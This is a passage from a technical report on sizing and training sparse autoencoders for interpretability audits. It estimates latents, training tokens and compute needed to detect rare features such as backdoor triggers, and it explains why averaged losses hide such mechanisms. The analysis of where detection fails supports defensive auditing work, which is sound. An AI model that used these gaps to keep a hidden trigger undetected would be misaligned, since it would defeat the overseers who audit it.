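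Real SAEs seem to use more latents than that. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied SAEs of five designs on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. For concepts such as temperature, colour and the day of the week, the reconstruction kept improving as the number of latents grew well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. When the concept was the calendar year, most SAEs had some latents that fired on a particular final digit, and so once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. These dictionaries had at most about 65,000 latents, and the study did not establish whether the number of latents per manifold would keep growing in a much larger dictionary.

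In the allocation model, the lowest firing rate that a dictionary reaches is proportional to $N^{-(1+\min(\alpha,\beta))}$. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE had about 11 times as many alive latents as the smallest, and its threshold was about 11 times lower. If α were 0.5 and manifolds took up few latents, the threshold should have been almost 40 times lower. Within this model, then, the smaller exponent must be close to zero. Either firing rates nearly follow Zipf's law, or they fall faster and manifolds absorb many of the latents. The thresholds are consistent with both explanations, and both lead to a requirement of about 1/*p* alive latents.

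### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary also divides what a smaller one already covers among more latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven more specific ones in the largest. In the same part of the dictionary, the two larger SAEs also covered a new subject, earthquakes, with a group of latents that had no counterpart in the smallest.

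In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask estimated how much of the growth reflects new information. They trained eight SAEs on the small language model GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and copied latents one at a time from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Adding a latent that carries new information should improve the reconstruction, while adding one whose information the smaller SAE already represents should make the reconstruction overshoot.

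Of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE, 657 pointed in directions unlike any in the smallest. Adding 628 of these to the smallest SAE improved its reconstruction, while adding most of the other 879 made it worse. Across their experiments, about 35% of a larger SAE's latents were new in this sense. The first doubling of the dictionary reduced the reconstruction error by 18%, but the last, which added 49,152 latents, reduced it by only about 5%.

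#### Latents for combinations

Some latents in larger dictionaries combine several simpler features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, but each description needs two of them. With nine latents, one for each combination, a blue square needs only one, which reduces the sparsity penalty.

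To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions of the latents in a 49,152-latent dictionary. The second SAE broke the latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. These parts resembled latents in smaller SAEs trained directly on the model.

Combinations can compete with rare features for latents. Take two features of strength *a* at right angles to each other. On tokens where both fire, replacing their two latents with one for the pair lowers the loss by

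$$(2-\sqrt{2})\,\lambda a - \tfrac{\lambda^2}{4}$$

With λ = 5, as in the Claude SAEs, and *a* = 10, this is about 23. A latent for a missing feature of the same strength saves $(a-\lambda/2)^2$, or about 56, on each token where the feature fires. A pair of known features will therefore get a latent before the missing feature does if the pair occurs more than about two and a half times as often. There are far more possible pairs than features, so many of the extra latents in a larger dictionary can go to pairs before one goes to a rare feature.

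#### When splitting reverses

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is often temporary. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. The smallest SAE had a latent for the prefix "a" that fired on nearly all relevant inputs. In the SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent closest to it missed most of the inputs with prefixes such as "ab" and "as", which had their own latents. The SAE with 131,072 latents had both the specific latents and a general one that again fired on nearly all relevant inputs.

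The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many latents per input as the largest. Too strict a limit on active latents may therefore cause much of the splitting, because it prevents "a" and "ab" from both being active on the same input. An auditor who enlarges a dictionary should check whether this limit also needs to be loosened.

### What larger dictionaries gain

Features in a small dictionary usually reappear in larger ones. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, about 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 latents had a close match in all five larger dictionaries, and more common features were more likely to persist. This fits the prediction that larger dictionaries keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

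Their mathematical guarantee is much weaker than this suggests. It applies to a feature only if its firing rate exceeds some constant *C* times the combined firing rates of all the features ranked beyond the dictionary's size *m*:

$$p_i \;\ge\; C \sum_{j>m} p_j$$

The theorem covers any dictionary whose loss is within a fixed factor of the best possible, and such a dictionary can omit a rare feature. If firing rates follow the power law above with α = 0.5, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as the cube root of *m*, which is a few hundred for 100 million latents, up to a constant. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations, but an auditor cannot rely on the theorem to guarantee that rare features are recovered.

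The benefit of a larger dictionary varies by model. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026) taught four language models facts about fictional authors, then tried to remove one author at a time by suppressing the latents most specific to that author. They measured selectivity, the increase in the model's loss on that author divided by the increase on the others. As the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 latents, selectivity rose from 3.1 to 6.1 in a one-billion-parameter Llama model and from 1.1 to 5.5 in GPT-2 Large, but fell from 2.3 to 2.0 in GPT-2 Small. The latents active on the chosen author also overlapped less with those active on the others in larger dictionaries, except in GPT-2 Small. The experiment shows that extra latents can separate similar subjects, but the researchers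 already knew which subjects to look for.

A larger dictionary can even do worse. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On the outputs of attention layers, the larger dictionary preserved the model's performance less consistently than the smaller one when both had the same number of active latents. They suggested feature splitting as a cause but did not test this.

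Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend trying several for the task at hand. For an audit, this means keeping the smaller dictionaries, because a broad latent that splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary may be the easiest way to tell that a rare input belongs to a worrying category.

### Sizing a dictionary for a rare feature

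By the inverse-frequency rule, a dictionary needs about 10⁸ alive latents for a 50% chance of including the feature in the running example (*p* = 10⁻⁸). The table compares this with existing SAEs, assuming the rule also holds for the much smaller Qwen3 dictionaries.

| Dictionary | Alive latents | Frequency with a 50% chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Larger Qwen3 SAEs of He and colleagues | At most 65 thousand | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ or higher |
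| Smallest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE | 1.0 million | 10⁻⁶ |
| Middle Claude 3 Sonnet SAE | 2.7 million | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Largest Claude 3 Sonnet SAE | 12 million | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Needed for the running example | 100 million | 10⁻⁸ |

Even the largest Claude SAE falls short by a factor of about eight. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, a dictionary with 10⁸ latents would have about 820 billion encoder and decoder weights for a single layer. If 65% of the latents were dead, as in the largest Claude SAE, getting 10⁸ live latents would require nearly three times as many weights.

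This is a minimum for planning. The rule comes from three SAEs on one layer of one model, and 10⁸ alive latents is well outside the range they covered. The rule also gives only an even chance of inclusion, but a detection floor requires reliable recovery.

The rule must also account for strength. A feature half as strong as others with the same firing rate reduces the loss by at most a quarter as much, so it competes like a feature at least four times rarer. For the running example, that would mean at least 400 million alive latents.

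A mechanism triggered by a combination of common features, such as the earlier pairing of a configuration file with a date format, is even harder to isolate. A modest-sized dictionary could reconstruct the joint input well with a separate latent for each feature. Adding a latent for the pair would reduce only part of the sparsity penalty, and only on one token in a hundred million, so even a dictionary with 10⁸ alive latents would be unlikely to include it.

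## Choosing how much data to train on

A dictionary with 10⁸ alive latents can still miss the feature in the running example if the feature occurs too few times in the training sample. The number of occurrences needed depends on the feature's strength but not directly on its rarity, so the number of training tokens *T* has to grow in proportion to 1/*p*.

### How many occurrences a latent needs

Suppose someone had marked every token on which the feature fires. Averaging the activation vectors on *m* of those tokens, then subtracting the average over all tokens, gives the feature's own vector plus noise from everything else active at the time. If the rest of the activation has variance σ² and is unrelated from one occurrence to the next, the average squared length of this noise is σ²/*m*. The cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is then about

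$$\cos\theta \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(m\,a^2)}}$$

In the running example, *a*² is 1 and σ² is about 100. Five occurrences give a cosine of 0.22, a hundred give 0.71 and a thousand give 0.95. A feature half as strong needs four times as many occurrences for the same accuracy. The firing rate does not appear in the formula, but it determines how much text contains *m* occurrences:

$$T = \frac{m}{p}$$

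With *m* = 1,000 and *p* = 10⁻⁸, the sample must contain 10¹¹ tokens.

The figure of 1,000 is an assumption. SAE training has to learn which tokens belong together without any being marked, which should take more examples. Latents for common features remove some of the noise, which should reduce the number needed. The evidence from random seeds below suggests that 1,000 may be too low.

Repeating a small sample is a poor substitute for training on more text. Eight passes over text in which the feature occurs five times would give the SAE forty chances to learn from it, but the noise would come from the same five contexts each time.

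### Estimating the compute

Templeton and colleagues note that the compute needed to train an SAE scales with the number of latents times the number of training steps. If a dictionary needs about 1/*p* alive latents, as the inverse-frequency rule implies, and *m*/*p* tokens, compute grows as 1/*p*², so a feature ten times rarer requires a hundred times as much.

To estimate the cost in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications), assume one layer with *d* = 4,096 dimensions, *N* = 1/*p* latents, none of them dead, and one pass over the data. The encoder and decoder have *Nd* weights each. Using a weight once takes a multiplication and an addition, and computing the corrections to the weights takes about twice as many operations again. The total is

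$$C = 12\,N d\,T = \frac{12\,d\,m}{p^2} \approx 4.9\times 10^{23}$$

for the running example. Most of these operations involve latents that are off. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, skipped nearly all of them, leaving only the encoder's check of every latent on every token. In theory this saves up to a factor of six, reducing the estimate to 2*NdT*, or 8 × 10²².

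Producing the activations also requires running the language model, and a full pass through a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token. The table compares the two amounts of computation, using the sixfold saving.

| Firing rate *p* | Latents | Tokens | Operations to run the model | Operations to train the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁵ | 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
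| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁷ | 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| 10⁻⁸ | 10⁸ | 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 8 × 10²² |

For small dictionaries, most of the compute goes to running the model, and the total grows only as 1/*p*. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that producing activations from the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral-7B took about 25 times as long as training its autoencoder on them. Under the assumptions in the table, training the SAE starts to take more compute than running the model at about 2 million latents, and beyond that size the total approaches the 1/*p*² rule.

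Pretraining an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Training the SAE in the running example would take about a ninth as many operations, for a single layer. At *p* = 10⁻⁹, it would take about 11 times as many as pretraining the model. Memory is also an obstacle, because the SAE's 820 billion weights, plus the two running averages that the standard training algorithm keeps for each, would fill about 10 terabytes at four bytes per number.

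### Why the loss is a poor guide to the token budget

Researchers usually choose the amount of data by watching the loss, which tends to leave too little data for rare features. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of increasing size *N* until the loss stopped improving. The number of tokens needed grew only as about *N*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *N*^0.65 for GPT-4. They note that this trend can't continue indefinitely, since the number of tokens from which each latent learns would approach zero.

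If the rarest feature in a dictionary of size *N* has a firing rate proportional to 1/*N*, and the amount of training data grows as *N*^0.65, then the rarest feature occurs fewer times during training as the dictionary grows. With a dictionary a hundred times larger, it would occur only a fifth as many times. Templeton and colleagues' rule for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of compute has a similar effect, because the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

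Gao and colleagues trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They lacked the compute to train it until its loss converged. A feature with *p* = 10⁻⁸ would occur about 400 times in those 40 billion tokens.

### How rarely a rare latent learns

Training adjusts the weights after each batch of tokens by following the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. Gao and colleagues used batches of 131,072 tokens. At that size, a pass over 10¹¹ tokens makes about 763,000 updates, and only one in 763 of them would involve the running example's feature.

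Adam, the standard training algorithm, partly compensates for this by dividing each gradient by a running average of its recent size. With Gao and colleagues' settings, and if the latent fires on nothing else, one occurrence moves each weight by a total of about 23 times the learning rate, the basic step size. A steady gradient could move a weight by up to 763 times the learning rate before the next occurrence.

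Adam also adds a small constant to the divisor. If the constant is large compared with the gradients, it cancels the compensation. Gao and colleagues had to set it as low as 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, because averaging over a large batch makes gradients very small. The gradients for rare latents are among the smallest, so an auditor should check the constant.

### Dead latents and their remedies

A latent that never fires gets no gradient for its encoder weights, so ordinary training cannot revive it. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, distinguish two reasons a latent may never fire. Its input may be negative on every token, so ReLU always sets it to zero. In a TopK SAE, which keeps only the *k* most active latents on each token, a latent can also have positive inputs but never rank among the top *k*.

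#### Resampling

One remedy is to give dead latents new weights. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) sets out a simple version:

1. Find every latent that has not fired, and draw one random activation vector for each.
2. Reconstruct those vectors with the current SAE and compute the errors.
3. Point each dead latent's decoder direction along one of the errors, scaled to length one.
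4. Set its encoder weights to a tenth of the same direction and its offset to zero.

This puts latents back into use but rarely points them at a rare feature. In the running example, resetting a million latents would have about a 1% chance of drawing at least one token that contains the feature. If it did, the SAE's error on that token would have a squared length of about 36, of which the feature contributes 1, so the new direction would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.17 with the feature.

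#### Auxiliary losses

Gao and colleagues instead added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones. For each token, this loss uses the dead latents with the highest inputs, typically 512, and has a weight of 1/32 in the total loss. It increases compute by about 10%. They also initialized each latent's encoder and decoder in the same direction. Up to 90% of latents died without such measures, compared with 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE.

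Later work reports similar improvements. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), an auxiliary loss reduced the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports at most 3 dead latents out of 16,384. But a low count means only that the latents fire. The error they learn to reconstruct comes mostly from common features, so a dictionary with no dead latents may still have no latents for rare features.

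Both remedies can also damage a latent that has correctly learned a rare feature. Gao and colleagues typically treated a latent as dead during training if it had not fired for 10 million tokens. A perfect latent for the running example would be classed as dead about 90% of the time. Resampling would then erase it, and an auxiliary loss could shift it towards reconstructing some more common error. A window of 300 million tokens would reduce the chance of this misclassification to about 5%.

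#### Deaths that have nothing to do with rarity

Many latents die because of how the activations are distributed. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. They found almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on the protein model AlphaFold3. In the worst-affected layers, a few dimensions had large values that barely changed from token to token. A latent whose starting weights pointed away from this constant offset could never fire.

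The ratio γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖ measures how large the average activation vector μ is relative to σ, which holds the standard deviation of each dimension. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ was a strong predictor of how many latents were dead before training began. Subtracting the average activation first reduced the share of dead latents from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. All the language models tested could support SAEs without dead latents, so this problem may not affect a typical audit, but γ takes little compute to check.

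#### Dead or merely rare

Templeton and colleagues counted dead latents (2%, 35% and 65% in the three Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs) using a sample of only 10⁷ tokens. The chance that a latent with firing rate *p* does not fire in a sample of *S* tokens is about $e^{-pS}$. A latent that fires on one token in 12 million, roughly the frequency threshold of the largest SAE, therefore had a 43% chance of being counted as dead. A latent that never fired in the sample could plausibly have a true rate as high as 3 × 10⁻⁷.

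Some of the roughly 22 million latents counted as dead in the largest SAE may therefore represent rare features, while others may fire by accident. *SynthSAEBench* reports that latents counted as dead in its artificial tests still fired occasionally, and attributes this to poor training. To distinguish these cases, an auditor can count each latent's firings over the whole training run and examine the text where the rarest ones fired.

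### Reconstruction converges before the latents do

An SAE may appear to have been trained on enough data long before its latents stop changing. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, across three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B) and four SAE designs.

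A latent counted as shared with the reference if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same reference latent. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the average number of active latents across a batch. "Loss recovered" measures how well Gemma still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations, where 1 means no damage. Its values come from one SAE configuration with 16,384 latents.

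| Training tokens | Loss recovered (Gemma) | Latents shared (Gemma) | Latents shared (Qwen3) | Latents shared (Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 16.9% | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 28.9% | 18.2% | 14.9% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | (reference) | (reference) | (reference) |

Other standard tests also did not show whether the latents had settled. Accuracy at identifying a chosen concept from a single latent changed little with the amount of training data, and scores for how well a written description predicts a latent's activity rose in some configurations and fell in others.

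The study has some weaknesses. In two of its three examples of matched pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. This suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights, which would make them agree more than independent runs. The smaller runs may also have had fewer training steps, which could account for some of the difference. Even the largest sample was too small to give much direct evidence about features as rare as the one in the running example.

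Ghosh and colleagues also tried choosing activations that were as different from one another as possible. This method favoured unusually long activation vectors and led to worse reconstruction of typical activations than random sampling did. They did not test whether the method helped SAEs learn rare concepts.

#### The recovery theorem

The paper also proves a theorem about when training on part of the data should recover the same latents. Let $\bar{E}_1$ be the matrix of encoder directions learned from *M* activation vectors, and $\bar{E}_q$ the matrix learned from a random fraction *q* of them. For any fixed *q* above zero,

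$$\min_P \lVert \bar{E}_q - \bar{E}_1 P\rVert_F \to 0 \quad \text{as } M \to \infty$$

where *P* reorders the latents and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The same holds for the decoder. The theorem requires four conditions:

- Both runs have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the true average for every possible setting of the weights.
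- Training comes close to the best solution for its sample.
- The best solution is unique, apart from the order of the latents.

The theorem gives no sample size at which the latents should agree. A rare feature changes the average loss by at most *p·a*², so the average loss on a sample can be very close to the true average even when the sample doesn't contain the feature. The last two conditions are also doubtful in practice, because SAEs trained on identical data often learn different latents.

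### Agreement between random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which determines their initial weights. By the same standard Ghosh and colleagues later used, SAEs with 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Agreement rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues also found that the share of matching directions fell as dictionaries grew, from 92% at 512 latents to 87% at 4,096 and 55% at 32,768.

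Rare latents tend to agree least across seeds. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 500 million tokens of Pythia-160M activations and measured the average cosine between matched latents from different seeds. The third column gives the number of firings in the training sample, calculated from their firing rates.

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Firings in training | Average cosine |
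|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 50–1,200 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 1,200–27,000 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 27,000–600,000 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 600,000–13 million | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 13–300 million | 0.96 |

Latents that fired up to 1,200 times were therefore far from reproducible, although the averaging formula predicts good accuracy from 1,000 occurrences of a feature like the one in the running example. If reliable recovery takes 27,000 occurrences, the running example needs 2.7 trillion tokens and 27 times the compute estimated above.

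A shortage of latents, which more data alone would not solve, may explain part of this pattern. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with ten times as many features as latents, the number of latents each group of features received was roughly proportional to the group's frequency raised to the power 1.4, so rare groups received less than a proportional share.

The link with frequency is also weaker in other experiments. In the Pythia SAEs of Paulo and Belrose, the latents that fired most often appeared under every seed, and those that fired least often appeared under only one. Between these extremes, however, many latents without a match fired more often than the shared ones.

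Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds. They called a latent unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of the other runs, and stable if it reappeared in at least 95%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. At 0.18%, a latent fires about 1.8 million times in the billion tokens they used, so a lack of examples cannot be the main reason for most of this instability. More training reduced the share of unstable latents, but it was still about 8% at 10 billion tokens.

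Some latents may be unstable across seeds because several sets of directions can describe the same small region of activation space, and each run finds a different set. Consistent with this, the unstable latents from different seeds covered much the same region even though their individual directions differed. An auditor who finds an unmatched latent should therefore check whether a group of latents in the other run represents the same thing.

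Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, and that a dictionary built from the most reproducible latents explained about as much variance as an ordinary one. Both results are averages over typical text, so unstable latents may still matter on rare inputs. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no match in any of eight others, and that many unmatched latents had clear interpretations. An auditor looking for rare mechanisms should keep and inspect these latents.

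### What an auditor should log

The log should include the number of distinct training tokens, *T*, separately from the number of passes over them. If the target firing rate is *p*, the expected number of firings is *pT*, and the chance that the feature never occurred is about $e^{-pT}$. The log should include both figures, because the chance that the feature never occurred is only 0.7% even when just five firings are expected. If the training data is not a random sample of typical text, the auditor needs the firing rate in that data instead.

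The log should also record how long a latent could go without firing before it counted as dead during training, and how large a sample was used for the final count of dead latents. Both numbers should be several times 1/*p*.

Finally, the auditor should train at least two SAEs with different seeds on the same tokens and report their agreement for each band of firing rates. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting agreement between seeds alongside reconstruction loss, and Song and colleagues recommend breaking it down by frequency. In their own SAEs, agreement averaged about 0.8 overall but was 0.51 among the rarest latents. If no latent fires as rarely as the target, the auditor should record that in the log. Agreement between seeds cannot reveal a feature that every run missed.

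## Judging a dictionary by its effect on outputs

Reconstruction loss depends on the length of the vector that a mechanism writes, which can be a poor guide to how much the mechanism changes the model's output. An auditor can measure the effect on outputs instead, but the problem of averaging remains, because researchers usually average output effects over typical text too.

### Vector length and output effect

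In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) give an example of a long vector with little effect. They examined the direction along which activations vary most before layer 10 of GPT-2 small. On every token except the first, which they left alone because its value in this direction is extreme, they replaced the component in this direction with one from a different text. This barely changed the model's predictions, and each of the next 29 directions of greatest variation had a larger effect. An ordinary SAE nevertheless reproduced the direction faithfully and had a cluster of 593 latents pointing partly away from it. An SAE trained on the model's outputs had two latents in the same cluster.

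Errors of equal length can also differ in their effects. Engels and colleagues cite a finding that SAE errors raise a model's loss more than random changes of the same length do. Follow-up work found no such difference when the random changes were replaced with changes pointing from one real activation towards another.

The effect on outputs also depends on the layer. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replaced the activations of Llama-3-8B with SAE reconstructions at eight layers. The model's top prediction matched the original 67% of the time when the replacement was at layer 30, but less than 1% of the time when it was at layer 4. The early reconstructions were less accurate, and later layers amplified their errors. The early-layer figures may overstate the damage, because the test kept only the most active latents on each token, whether or not the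 SAE was built to work that way. Results varied much less between layers in GPT-2 small.

### Measures of downstream loss

Downstream loss is the change in a model's outputs when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Let *y* be the model's probabilities for the next token and *ŷ* its probabilities after the replacement. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\hat{y}) = \sum_{v} y_v \ln\frac{y_v}{\hat{y}_v}$$

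where *v* runs over every possible next token. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and large when *ŷ* gives little probability to tokens that *y* favours. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

A simpler measure is the increase in cross-entropy, the model's loss on the actual next token, but it can mislead an auditor. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the SAE has no latent for it. The reconstruction may then remove the backdoor and restore sensible predictions. On ordinary text that contains the trigger, cross-entropy would fall, so the omission would look like an improvement. KL divergence would show the omission as an error, because it is positive whenever the reconstruction changes the model's predictions.

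Many papers report the fraction of loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here *L* is the cross-entropy, measured separately with the activations set to zero, with the reconstruction, and with the original activations. Gao and colleagues point out that setting activations to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can score well. Their SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of the loss on GPT-4. They preferred to measure the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss that GPT-4 has with the reconstruction in place, which was only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

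On average, reconstruction loss and downstream loss tend to rise and fall together. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries while keeping the number of active latents fixed, both output measures followed a power law in the reconstruction loss. An auditor comparing dictionaries of one design may therefore learn little from the average downstream loss beyond what the reconstruction loss already shows.

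### Training on outputs

Braun and colleagues also used the outputs as a training objective. Their end-to-end SAEs minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL} + \phi\sum_i f_i(x)\right]$$

where φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty and the language model's own weights stay fixed. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary SAE needed 69 active latents per token to keep the increase in cross-entropy to about 0.145. An end-to-end SAE needed 28. With equal numbers of active latents, the end-to-end SAEs caused less than 45% of the ordinary SAEs' increase in loss.

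An SAE can match a model's outputs without preserving the computation behind them. In the end-to-end SAEs, activations at later layers differed greatly from the originals, and different random seeds produced quite different latents. A second version, which also penalised reconstruction errors at later layers, largely solved both problems and needed 37 active latents per token. Training either version took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training an ordinary SAE.

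Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, obtained similar benefits by training on reconstruction first and adding the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this final stage is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\right)$$

with α reset on every batch so that the two terms are equal in size. This reduced the gap in cross-entropy by 20–50% and usually matched full end-to-end training, but results on interpretability tests were mixed. A very small adjustment to the SAE captured more than half of the benefit. Karvonen takes this as a sign that ordinary SAEs share a common error that is easy to correct.

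Correcting a common error does not add latents for rare features. The feature in the running example (*p* = 10⁻⁸) has a 78% chance of not occurring in 25 million tokens. *ScopeSAE* (2026) includes a similar experiment that fine-tunes only the decoder. This fine-tuning cannot change which activations a latent responds to, so it cannot create a detector for a feature that the encoder misses.

Braun and colleagues also consider fewer alive latents better, other things being equal. That makes sense for a concise account of typical behaviour, but an auditor looking for rare mechanisms shouldn't use the same criterion.

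### Why a large output effect can still average away

Let *D* be the average KL divergence that omitting a mechanism causes on a token where it fires. To a first approximation, the two kinds of training assign the omission these costs:

$$\text{reconstruction: } p\,a^2 \qquad\qquad \text{outputs: } p\,D$$

The second formula ignores interactions between omissions, which can be large because later layers are nonlinear. It also assumes that the effect falls on the token where the mechanism is active. If the model uses the mechanism's result later in the text, *D* must include the divergence on those later tokens.

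Compare a common mechanism that tracks text formatting with a rare one that responds to a trigger:

| Mechanism | *p* | *a*² | *D* (nats) | Reconstruction cost | Output cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 10⁻³ | 10 | 0.001 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Trigger | 10⁻⁸ | 1 | 10 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |

Omitting the formatting mechanism increases reconstruction error a million times as much as omitting the trigger mechanism does. It increases output error far less disproportionately, but still ten times as much, even though the trigger mechanism has 10,000 times the effect on outputs when it fires. If the two mechanisms had equal effects per firing, the ratio for output error would be 100,000, the ratio of their firing rates.

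The SAEs that Braun and colleagues compared in detail raised the average loss by 0.12 to 0.15 nats, more than a million times the increase from missing the trigger mechanism. Their definition of a functionally important feature refers to the model's behaviour on the training distribution, so it also gives little weight to a mechanism that is rarely active there. Parameter decomposition, which also trains on outputs, has the same averaging problem.

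Statistical guarantees about the average loss don't help detect rare mechanisms either. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal derive an upper limit on a model's true average loss from its loss with an SAE reconstruction in place. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 text samples, the allowance for sampling error alone was about 0.75 bits. A mechanism that fires on one token in a hundred million and changes the loss there by 17 bits, about the most possible in their setup, shifts the average by 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ bits. The allowance is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to that level would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ samples.

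Averages can even hide changes in behaviours that researchers already know about. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trained SAEs to preserve the information that a simple linear predictor could extract from the activations. On ordinary web text, the average KL divergence was about 1–3% lower than for matched standard SAEs. But when the model had to complete sentences by choosing the correct one of two names, its accuracy was 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points lower.

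### What the reconstruction leaves out

An auditor might look for missing mechanisms in the SAE's error. Engels and colleagues split this error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the linear part shrank as dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant for a fixed number of active latents. They infer that features the SAE has not yet learned lie mainly in the linear part.

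To test this, they trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. A stronger method of choosing latents for each token left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If this part does not consist of missing features, a larger dictionary may never remove it.

The nonlinear part of the error still affects the model. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model recovered performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. An auditor can test a suspicious input the same way by checking whether the behaviour disappears under the reconstruction and returns when the error is added back. If so, the SAE's latents do not fully account for the behaviour.

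The total error is little help in judging how well a dictionary captures rare features. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens, so much of the error comes from inputs that are consistently hard to reconstruct. The running example's feature would have had only a 0.25% chance of appearing among the study's roughly 247,000 activations.

### Comparing with partly random dictionaries

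To test how much standard scores depend on learned latents, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions. In one, described earlier, the decoder directions kept a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. Another fixed the decoder directions at random values, and the third fixed the encoder directions instead.

The table shows results for one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B. Concept probing measures how accurately the best single latent identifies a concept, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing latents can change one fact about a subject, such as which country a city is in, without changing the others.

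| SAE | Explained variance | Concept probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
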